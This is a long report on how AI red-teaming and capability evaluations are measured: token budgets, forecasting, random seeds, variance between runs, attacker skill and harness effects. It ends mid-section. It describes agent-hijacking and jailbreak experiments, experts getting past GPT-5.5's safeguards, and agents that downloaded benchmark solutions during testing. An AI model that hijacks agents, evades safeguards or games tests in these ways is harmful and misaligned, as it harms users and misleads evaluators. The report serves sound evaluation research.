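Some of the best evidence that the budget can determine the result comes from hacking tasks. OpenAI cites an AISI evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. Read literally, the 59% is a relative gain in progress through the task, not a gain of 59 percentage points.

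The evaluation used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. McFadyen and colleagues, based largely at AISI, describe one range, The Last Ones, which has 32 milestones leading to a final objective. A model's score is the share of milestones it reaches. Each model gets five runs of up to 100 million tokens, counting input, output and reasoning. During a run, the harness shows the model whether it has completed the whole task but gives no signals of partial credit.

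AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that three of the five models tested on this range were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already reached most of the milestones. The paper estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the range, and reports that no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

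Shorter tasks show a similar pattern. In the March 2026 study, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens on a set of narrow hacking tasks, along with a tool that condensed earlier history so they could keep working. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI cautions that the samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate the true rates precisely.

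The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Among models released over the previous year, the horizon's upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI explains that longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and that removing the cap helps newer models most because they are the ones able to finish such tasks.

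### Why such a score is a lower bound

When a run ends at 10 million tokens without success, the model may be unable to do the task or may have needed 11 million. The score counts both as failures. Under the same procedure, the true success rate at 100 million tokens is at least as high as at 10 million, because anything the model solved by 10 million tokens stays solved. The measured rates may not show this, since they come from only five runs. If the success rate was still rising when the test stopped, the model's limit is higher than the score, but the test doesn't show by how much. OpenAI asks evaluators in this position to describe their score as performance under that harness and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

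A flat curve is stronger evidence, but only about the procedure that produced it. McFadyen and colleagues saw almost no gain on one software benchmark when they raised the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. They warn that a different harness or way of spending tokens might still have brought gains. Limits on turns or time can also create a false plateau.

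An evaluator can draw the whole curve of success rate against token budget without extra runs by recording how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded in each run. The curve's height at any budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. This gives the result for every budget below the one used, assuming the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit. The reader can then see whether success was still rising at the full budget and compare two models at a budget they share.

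McFadyen and colleagues argue that both ends of the curve matter for safety. The high end indicates what a well-funded group could do, while the low end indicates what someone with little money could do, which is important for judging how many people could misuse the model. Two systems with the same score at 50 million tokens could differ greatly at 1 million, and reporting a single number would hide that difference.

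Evaluators must also report how they divided the tokens among runs. A hundred million tokens could cover one long run or ten runs of 10 million each. On The Last Ones, where no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, ten short runs would all have failed. In the formula, p was effectively zero for completing the range in a short run, and repeating a run doesn't help when p is zero. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading the budget over separate runs helped most on self-contained questions without a persistent environment, such as those in HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam.

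### Forecasting beyond the tested budget

Large budgets are expensive, so evaluators would like to predict success rates at those budgets from fewer attempts. Suppose they have made 100 attempts at each goal and want to estimate the success rate at 1,000. The naive approach treats each goal's observed success rate as its true chance of success per attempt, then calculates the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. This fails for goals with no observed successes, because it treats them as impossible. A goal with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, yet it would almost certainly produce at least one in 1,000.

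Another common approach is to draw a line through the early part of the curve and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues list several statistical faults in this method. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and a pattern that holds at large budgets may not yet appear at small ones. Kazdan and colleagues instead model how difficulty varies across goals with the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves, and predict from that model.

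Feng and colleagues applied the same idea to attacks. They forecast the success rate at N attempts as 1 − (1 − A)(n/N)^α, where A is the success rate at n attempts and α describes how quickly the remaining failures shrink. They get α by fitting the beta distribution to the log. If A is 60% at 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. Across 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the naive approach.

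That is a good result for a tenfold extension, but it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that n attempts per task cannot, in general, determine the success rate for more than n attempts, even with an unlimited supply of tasks. For example, a task with p = 0.1% and a task with p = 0 look almost identical after 16 attempts, because the first nearly always fails all 16 and the second always does. Over 1,000 attempts, the first has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, while the second still has no chance.

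To measure the gap in practice, Singh and Singh used published data in which a Llama 3 model had tried each of 140 programming-contest problems 10,000 times. Its success rate at 1,000 attempts was about 29%. A tester with only 16 attempts per problem could have narrowed this rate only to between 22% and 50%. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to almost a single value. The range doesn't always shrink this much, and they found no simple summary of difficulty that predicts when it will. They ask evaluators to distinguish clearly between direct measurements, the range that the data allow, and any forecast from a model.

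Forecasts can also extrapolate to more inputs instead of more attempts at each one. A developer might test 1,000 inputs before release and then serve millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test input produces a given bad output. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of inputs that score at least as high. These points often lie close to a straight line, and extending that line gives a forecast for the worst input in a much larger set.

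When Jones and colleagues tested requests about dangerous substances, forecasts extrapolated from 900 inputs to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. They tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is easier than checking whether an answer is useful. They also drew the test inputs and the later inputs from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. These conditions exclude much of red teaming, where an attacker looks for kinds of input that nobody has tried.

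Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues report that similar methods accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on requests outside their evaluation set. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was almost two orders of magnitude too low, even though the larger set of prompts was only about eight times as large as the smaller one.

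Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the straight-line forecast fails when the highest scores don't follow the line, or when the larger set contains a rare kind of input missing from the test set. A forecast based only on common inputs cannot account for the second problem. Errors in this direction are the dangerous ones because they make a system look safer than it is.

On this evidence, a forecast to ten times as many attempts is useful if the attempts are independent, the inputs come from the same source and the evaluator has checked the method against held-out results. Forecasts beyond that range are guesses. There is hardly any basis for forecasting the results of adaptive search, and AISI lists predicting high-budget agent performance from lower-budget runs as an open question.

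### Attackers have no fixed budget

A security specialist might object that if the attempt budget in a test is arbitrary, the result is too. Real attackers don't stop after 50 attempts because an evaluator chose that number. They can share what they find, run thousands of attempts in parallel and come back next month. Feng and colleagues argue similarly that success after many attempts is a more faithful measure of risk than success on the first.

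A small budget can't show that a system is safe, but the measure would be useless without a budget. As the number of attempts k grows, 1 − (1 − p)^k approaches 100% for any per-attempt failure rate p above zero, so a model that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in ten million would both end up with the worst possible score. An attacker would need far more attempts to break the second model, and the measure reflects that difference only when the budget is limited.

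Even without a fixed budget, attackers eventually run out of money, time or patience, or the provider closes their accounts. An evaluator can report how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Feng and colleagues found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, one method needed 484 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of requests, while another needed 320. Readers can compare those numbers with how many attempts they think a realistic attacker could make.

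OpenAI asks testers to match the budget to the adversary their claim is about. A test of resistance to experts should include the custom tools and effort an expert would bring, while a test with far more resources than any plausible attacker has could overstate the danger. Competent evaluators may disagree about the right budget, and their choice goes out of date as falling prices put larger budgets within reach of more people. If a report gives token counts and the prices on the day of the test, a later reader can at least recalculate the cost.

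## Random seeds and other sources of variation between runs

Two searches with the same attacker, target and budget can end very differently, because many steps involve random choices. Testers try to control this randomness with a seed, the number that starts a random number generator. A computer's "random" numbers come from a formula, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. For example, if an attack program randomly picks goal 12 to start with and then the third of five rewordings, restarting it with the same seed repeats both choices.

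Using the same seed for two runs works only as long as everything else stays the same. Once a different reply from the target changes the attacker's next message, the remaining random numbers are used to choose among different options, and the runs have little in common from then on.

### What a seed controls

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort the variation in AI agents by the layer where it enters, and point out that fixing a random seed does not keep a webpage unchanged or prevent a timeout. The table applies their approach to an adaptive search.

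| Source of variation | Does a seed fix it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| The attack program's random choices | Yes, while the target's replies stay the same | Recording each choice |
| The target's random choice of words | Often, if the tester runs the model; not reliably over a network | Repeating the attempt many times |
| Rounding on the server | No | Running the model locally with fixed hardware, software and batch size |
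| Dates, memory or documents that the harness adds to the input | No | Saving the complete input |
| Timeouts, retries and server errors | No | Logging errors separately from refusals |
| Websites, files and databases | No | Resetting them before each run |

Human attackers have no seed at all.

### Why a served model varies at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model always picks the token with the highest score, which should remove chance from its replies. Yet the same prompt can still get different answers from a company's server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding:

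1. To score each possible next token, the model adds up long lists of numbers.
2. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of addition can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
3. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch. It divides the additions among the cores of its processor, and the fastest way to divide them depends on the size of the batch. A different batch size can therefore mean a different order of addition.
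4. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.
5. The scores can therefore differ slightly from one request to the next. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are nearly tied for first place, the winner can change.
6. The chosen token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the rest of the answer may change too.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a parallel processor, gave exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against the common explanation that runs vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server would also repeat its answers if it received exactly the same requests from all its users, but a tester can't control other users' requests, so the answers can still vary.

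Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with fixed seeds, outputs still diverged at a small number of token positions. Such rare differences may not affect the replay of a single short answer, but they matter more in a search with hundreds of replies.

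Rounding also matters above temperature zero because it shifts the probabilities the model samples from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the shift was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding might therefore have an especially large effect when a model is about as likely to refuse as to comply.

According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), special arithmetic routines can make a model's outputs identical across runs and batch sizes, though they have drawbacks and only the server's operator can install them. Identical outputs are useful for replays and for finding bugs in the attack program. However, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that real chatbots don't normally run at temperature zero. To estimate a rate, the tester should use the settings that real users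 get and repeat the test.

### How much whole searches differ

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, measured how results vary between seeds. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves the situations it reaches and returns to them to explore further, and used it to attack an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. They compared two configurations, which differed in how the program decided whether it had seen a situation before. Each configuration had five 90-second runs, each with a different seed. The table shows the number of findings.

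| Configuration | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1337 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Compares full details | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

A tester who used only seed 42 would conclude that the second configuration finds eight times as much as the first. Without seed 42, both configurations average 1.75, so the difference in their overall averages comes from that one run.

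Bhatt and colleagues say that the averages appeared to settle after three or four seeds, but caution that they checked only one ordering of the seeds. If seed 42 had come last, the second configuration's average would have been 1.75 after four seeds and 4.6 after five. The data show that one seed is too few, but not that four are enough.

Most of their other comparisons used only seed 42. In one of them, giving the program extra rewards cut its findings from 16 to 1, which they describe as a 94% collapse. But 16 was the outlier, and 1 would have been an ordinary result for the same configuration with any of the other seeds. Elsewhere they report only 4 findings for what appears to be the same configuration, again with seed 42 and a 90-second limit. A time limit may add to the variation, since a slow server allows fewer attempts.

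ANGLER, an adaptive attacker for AI agents that operate websites, gave much steadier results. Huang, Lu and colleagues (*ANGLER*, 2026) tested eight models on nine simulated websites, with 100 attempts for each site and model. Success rates steadied after about 75 of the 100 attempts. They ran the full evaluation three times on one model, Qwen3-VL, with new random choices each time, and got success rates of 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. They report variation below two percentage points, but this is the standard deviation (1.8 points). The highest and lowest runs were 3.6 points apart.

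Much of the contrast with Go-Explore comes from the amount of data. Each ANGLER run had 900 attempts. If every attempt had independently succeeded with a probability of 12.6% (the average of the three runs), chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.1 points between runs. The observed standard deviation of 1.8 points is somewhat higher, but three runs are too few to tell whether the excess reflects more than chance.

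A Go-Explore run produces only a few findings. If findings occur independently, the standard deviation of their number is about the square root of the mean. That gives 1.3 for the first configuration, which matches what Bhatt and colleagues observed. For the second it gives 2.1, but they observed 6.0, so the small number of findings alone doesn't explain the spread.

Findings within a run are probably not independent. Go-Explore can return to a situation that produced findings and find more of the same, and all 16 findings with seed 42 were of one type. ANGLER chooses the next task without regard to earlier results, so it doesn't spend its budget on the easiest tasks. It also resets the website before each attempt, and a program checks whether the site has changed. In the Go-Explore study, 70–90% of the findings were false alarms.

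So neither "three or four seeds" nor "75 attempts" is a general rule. A running average also flattens simply because each new result counts for less. After 75 attempts, the next one can move the average by at most about 1.3 points, even if another run would give a very different result. Huang, Lu and colleagues make a similar point when explaining why they also repeated the whole evaluation.

Even ANGLER's modest spread between runs can undermine some comparisons. ANGLER scored 10.3%, 11.3% and 12.0% against Qwen3-VL in single runs that each switched off one of its three adaptive components. Huang, Lu and colleagues compare these figures with 14.6% from one run of the full version and conclude that all three components help. But the full version scored only 12.1% and 11.0% in its other two runs, so the drops could be due to chance. Their main result is stronger, because ANGLER's average score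 beat a non-adaptive attacker's on all eight models.

### 400 attacks on one target

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* shows the variation more fully because it reports 100 runs with each of four AI attackers. A run counted as a full success if the attacker broke into all three services on the target. A path is the sequence of phases in an attack.

| Attacker | Full successes in 100 runs | Different paths in 100 runs |
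|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 69 |

Earlier studies of this kind typically ran each model between one and ten times. At these success rates, if GPT-4o-mini and qwen were each run once, GPT-4o-mini would come out ahead only 42% of the time. They would tie 47% of the time, and qwen would come out ahead 11% of the time.

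A fault in the service can easily look like a property of the model, as happened with Claude. Overloaded servers cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and the harness recorded the error messages as refusals. An earlier draft of the study therefore reported a 42% refusal rate, which the author withdrew after checking the full logs. The other 61 runs were all full successes. The harness also failed to set Claude's temperature, so Claude ran at its default of 1.0 while the other three models ran at 0.3. Its number of paths is therefore hard to compare with theirs.

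The overload also meant that Claude's runs were not independent. Its success rate on one of the three services fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. Testers can reduce this risk by spreading reruns over several days and alternating between the models they want to compare.

The study recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target, reported with a confidence interval. For a success rate near 50%, 30 runs give a margin of about 18 percentage points either way, and 100 runs give about 10.

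### Differences that come from code

Two teams can follow the same written procedure and still get different results because their code differs. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox of 12 attack methods, reports that correcting errors in existing tools raised attack success rates by up to 28%, even though the model, requests and method stayed the same.

Some of the errors involved token sequences that don't correspond to any text a user could type. An attack program may work directly with tokens, but a real user can send only text, so a tool that misses these sequences could report an attack that nobody could carry out. In 94% of 3,000 attack runs, a stricter filter caught such sequences that existing tools had missed.

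Errors in batching code also changed models' answers. With standard code at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same 256-token answer in a batch as it gave alone only 19% of the time. Correcting the code raised this to 71%. The original mismatch was far larger than rounding would explain. Some tools also insert the current date into the model's input, so the same test may produce different results the next day. AdversariaLLM therefore saves the complete token sequence that the model receives at each step.

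Beyer and colleagues follow the noise through three stages of a safety evaluation: the dataset, the attack algorithm and the evaluation of responses.

Common datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and many researchers use a subset without explaining how they chose it. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is 42% to 58%, even for a model that always gives the same answers. The interval would be wider if it allowed for random responses or for real requests that differ from the dataset's.

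At the algorithm stage, small choices in the code can matter more than the size of the dataset. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack method on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups that differed in number format, filtering and the template that marks who is speaking. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. In another test on Llama 2, mishandling a single whitespace token, which is hard to notice because it is invisible in printed text, cut the rate from 91% to 63%.

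The evaluation stage adds differences in how the model generates its answers, how long they may be and which judge scores them.

Beyer and colleagues concede that small tests have advantages, since attacks are expensive to run and 50 prompts can be enough to show a very large effect. An effect that large is unlikely to be noise from a small sample, but it could still come from an error in the code, which would recur in every rerun.

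### Which uncertainty to report

A margin of error has little meaning unless the report states which sources of variation the margin covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin because they also allow for the choice of questions.

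NIST's *New Report* summarizes a publication whose statistical model separates variation between questions from variation within a question, which is the inconsistency of a model's answers to the same question. In one example, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set of logic questions. These averages don't show that the models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, or that their performance differed more from one table question to another than from one logic question to another.

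Keller and colleagues wrote about benchmarks, which have fixed questions. An adaptive search adds a further source of variation, because a lucky or unlucky run can affect many goals at once. If an evaluator runs R complete searches on the same G goals, the variance of the average success rate is roughly:

B/G + S/R + W/(G × R)

- B is the variance between goals, since some are harder than others.
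- S is the variance between whole searches, such as when one seed leads the attacker to a method that works on many goals.
- W is the remaining variance when the same goal is tried in different searches.

More reruns reduce the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged. If the claim is only about these goals, the first term drops out. Extra attempts at each goal cannot replace reruns, because they change the quantity being estimated.

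In the invented result of 7 goals out of 20, suppose that the same seven goals succeed in every search and the other thirteen never do. Ten reruns would all give 35%, so an evaluator might report no uncertainty. That would be right for these 20 goals, but for similar goals in general, the 95% interval would still run from about 18% to 57% because 20 goals is a small sample. Now suppose instead that every goal has a 35% chance of success in each search, independently of the others. A single search would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and averaging ten searches would reduce it to about 3.

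Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times and reporting how per-task results vary. The researchers, who used five runs per task, note that two models with the same average may differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. This difference matters because consistent failures are easier for developers to fix than failures that change from run to run.

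The number of reruns an evaluator needs depends on how much results vary between runs and on the size of the difference that matters. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Estimating ANGLER's mean success rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence would take about 13 runs, if the standard deviation of 1.8 points is right. Estimating the mean of the more variable Go-Explore configuration to within one finding would take about 140.

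Few evaluators can afford to run an expensive search 140 times. With three or five runs, they can list every result next to the mean, since a standard deviation based on so few runs is unreliable. They should also report what changed between runs, because three runs with new seeds on the same afternoon don't capture the variation that a different day, a different set of goals or another team's code would add.

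## Attackers, harnesses and the skill behind a result

The success rate of an adaptive search depends on both the target and the attacker. A low rate may mean that the target is robust or that the attacker is weak. Elicitation results are ambiguous in the same way, because a model can fail a task either because it lacks the ability or because its harness limits it.

### The agent-hijacking experiment

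In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an experiment where new attacks raised the success rate against an unchanged target from 11% to 81%. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, to make the agent do something its user never asked for.

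The target was an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was among the hardest to hijack at the time, but it is now over two years old, and current agents may behave quite differently. The test software was AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

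CAISI and red-teamers from the UK's AISI developed new attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks, then tested them on workspace tasks they had set aside. On those tasks, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so they did not depend on details of the workspace.

This version of Sonnet had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. But CAISI doesn't report how the predecessor did against the new attacks, so we can't tell whether the upgrade made the model safer overall or mainly stopped already known attacks.

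The team also tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files for ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when the team tried each attack 25 times. If all the attacks had been equally likely to work, the average after 25 attempts would have been close to 100%, so some probably almost never worked. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because a rare theft of a user's files may matter more than a frequent harmless email.

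CAISI published its improved version of AgentDojo, but its account doesn't give the number of red-teamers or the hours they spent on the new attacks, so another team can't tell how much skill and effort it took to get from 11% to 81%.

### How success depends on the attacker

The attacker is easier to vary in a controlled way when it is a model. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four models the same instructions and had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets, covering 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 obtained the most harmful grade of answer for 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%. These percentages appear to count a request if any of the nine targets gave an answer of that grade, which would make them higher than the rate for a typical target.

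The transcripts help explain the differences. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the attack. DeepSeek-R1 typically stopped after a success, sometimes citing its own ethical limits, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. As a result, Grok 3 Mini had the higher average harm score over whole conversations, even though DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests. An evaluator who had used only Qwen3 might have concluded that all nine targets were fairly safe.

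Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how attack success depends on the attacker's capability relative to the target's. They tested over 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests, using four automated attack methods and up to 25 attempts. They first retrained the attackers to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the results. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

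More capable models were better attackers, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between exam score and average success. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If a is the attacker's exam score, t is the target's and S is the success rate with the best of the four methods, the median relationship across targets was:

logit(S) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79, where logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)]

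For an attacker and target with equal scores, this gives a success rate of 31%. An attacker scoring 60% would succeed 8% of the time against a target scoring 80%. If they swapped roles, the rate would be 71%.

The formula describes a trend, and individual targets can deviate far from it. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also used the trend to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. But the forecast represents a human as a fixed exam score, and real testers can build tools. In 2026, AISI's experts bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse with an attack that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI says the experts used its coding agent, Codex, to build a custom harness for the attack.

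Exam scores also don't measure how well a model attacks other models. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight attacker models in a study of faithfulness failures. The most successful was the small Phi-3.5-mini, which succeeded on 10% of attempts against one target and 13% against another. The far larger Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on 4% and 3%.

Training can make an attacker more skilled, though the skill may not carry over to new kinds of goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), training raised an attacker's average success rate from 34% to 85% on familiar kinds of goals, but only from 21% to 29% on unfamiliar ones.

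OpenAI trained an attacker on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, compared several attackers on hijacking scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target:

1. GPT-5.5, writing one attack without any contact with the target, did about as well as the human competitors.
2. GPT-5.5 did much better with a tool that let it try attacks on the target and see what happened.
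3. GPT-Red, which began as GPT-5.5 and then went through extensive training as an attacker, did better still.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post about the same work, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. The same underlying model thus went from roughly human results to 84% through training and access to the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than humans in every way, since people may think of new kinds of attack. The comparison is also between attacks that people wrote for a competition and attacks that GPT-Red refined on OpenAI's internal copy of that competition.

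Even a very reliable attacker can overlook a technique. In the 400-run study of attacks on one vulnerable system, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest success rate, but it never reused a password found on one service to get into another. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* therefore warns that the model may miss weaknesses that involve several services.

### What identifies an attacker

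For another team to rerun a search, the record of an attacker model has to include:

- **Version and training.** The name of the base model is not enough, as GPT-Red shows. The record also needs to mention any retraining that removed refusals.
- **Prompt and settings.** These include the full instructions, any example attacks and the temperature.
- **Access to the target.** Some attackers see only the target's final reply. GPT-Red sometimes saw every step the target took and the probabilities of the words it chose.
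- **Memory.** Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. In another test, the harness let the attacker carry lessons from one goal to the next, which makes the order of the goals part of the procedure.
- **The scorer that guides the search.** Panfilov and colleagues found that changing this scorer barely affected success when all 25 attempts counted. It did matter when only the attempt that the scorer ranked highest counted.
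- **Refusals.** If the attacker declined to take part in a fifth of the searches, those searches say little about the target.

A human team is harder to describe. The basic facts are how many people took part, what expertise they had, how many hours they worked, how they were paid and what they knew about the target. A bonus for each success encourages testers to collect easy ones, while a flat fee gives them less reason to keep going after many failures. A tester who knows how the filters work, or has a list of attacks that worked on the previous version, has a large advantage over one who is new to the target.

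Hours can be an ambiguous measure of effort. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 says that AISI's attack took "six hours of expert red-teaming", which is much more informative than no figure but could mean one person working for six hours or three people working for two hours each.

A team's mix of expertise can determine whether it finds anything. When CAISI tested one of OpenAI's agent products, it found conventional security flaws that it first thought attackers couldn't exploit. OpenAI reports that the team then combined these flaws with an agent-hijacking attack and got past the protections about half the time. A team that knew only conventional security or only agent hijacking might have reported no serious problem. The record should also include who employed the testers. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives independence as one reason for bringing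 in outsiders, since it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

### How a harness changes measured ability

Long hacking tasks produce more text than a model can fit in its context window. Some harnesses use compaction, which condenses the earlier history and keeps the parts that matter for the task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on simulated computer networks with compaction. An evaluator whose harness lacked it would have underestimated what the model could do.

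*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the gap between the best and worst of six leading models in the standard harness (45.9% and 41.0%).

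In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) object that most such comparisons rest on a single run of each setup. They cite a study in which ten runs of the same setup on a similar benchmark differed by up to 6 points. To separate the effect of the harness from chance, they ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated many of the runs.

On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were no more than 5 points, allowing for uncertainty. But OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led another harness by 14 points with a different model on the hard tasks, so no harness was best for every model.

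*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found small effects on success. Across 642 tasks, differences between the three models explained 2.7% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between the three harnesses explained 0.3%. The harness affected token use more than success, with one model using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. These results are evidence against the broad claim by Zhang and colleagues, at least for programming tasks and harnesses that already work well.

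The large effects tend to appear when a harness lacks something that the model or the task needs. OpenCode's 8-to-9-point deficit coincided with replies that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. Liu and Han also cite a harness that scored 19% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73% with a complete one. Hiding an ability with a poor harness seems to be much easier than adding one with an elaborate harness.

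A harness can also make a model look better than it is, or hide differences between models. Liu and Han initially allowed web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes harnesses that carry out all the critical steps themselves, so that strong and weak models get the same score.

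Newer models may be less sensitive to the harness, but the evidence is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores for GPT-4o that ranged from 23% to 39% across harnesses, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73% to 78%. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses and found that better models' results varied less across them when a task could count as passed without full credit, but not when passing required full credit.

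*Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) lists the minimum record of a harness as the model, the harness version, the version of the task set and a hash of the environment. A hash is a short code computed from files, and it changes if anyone alters them. The exact harness version matters because popular harnesses change often. Liu and Han cite more than two releases a day.

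Evaluators should also record whether they tested the model with its refusals intact. For its cyber tests of GPT-5.5, CAISI used the launch version and switched to a version with reduced refusals whenever the model declined. That is a sensible way to find out what the model can do, but the result is for a combination of versions that ordinary users never had.

### METR's re-evaluation

Tasks and harnesses have to change eventually, and an evaluator can keep old and new results comparable by measuring the effect of the change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is a good example. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026 it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53, and moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect.

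METR tested some models under every combination of the two changes, which lets readers separate their effects. Readers couldn't have done this if METR had made both changes at once and published only the new scores. The table shows the estimated time horizons in minutes.

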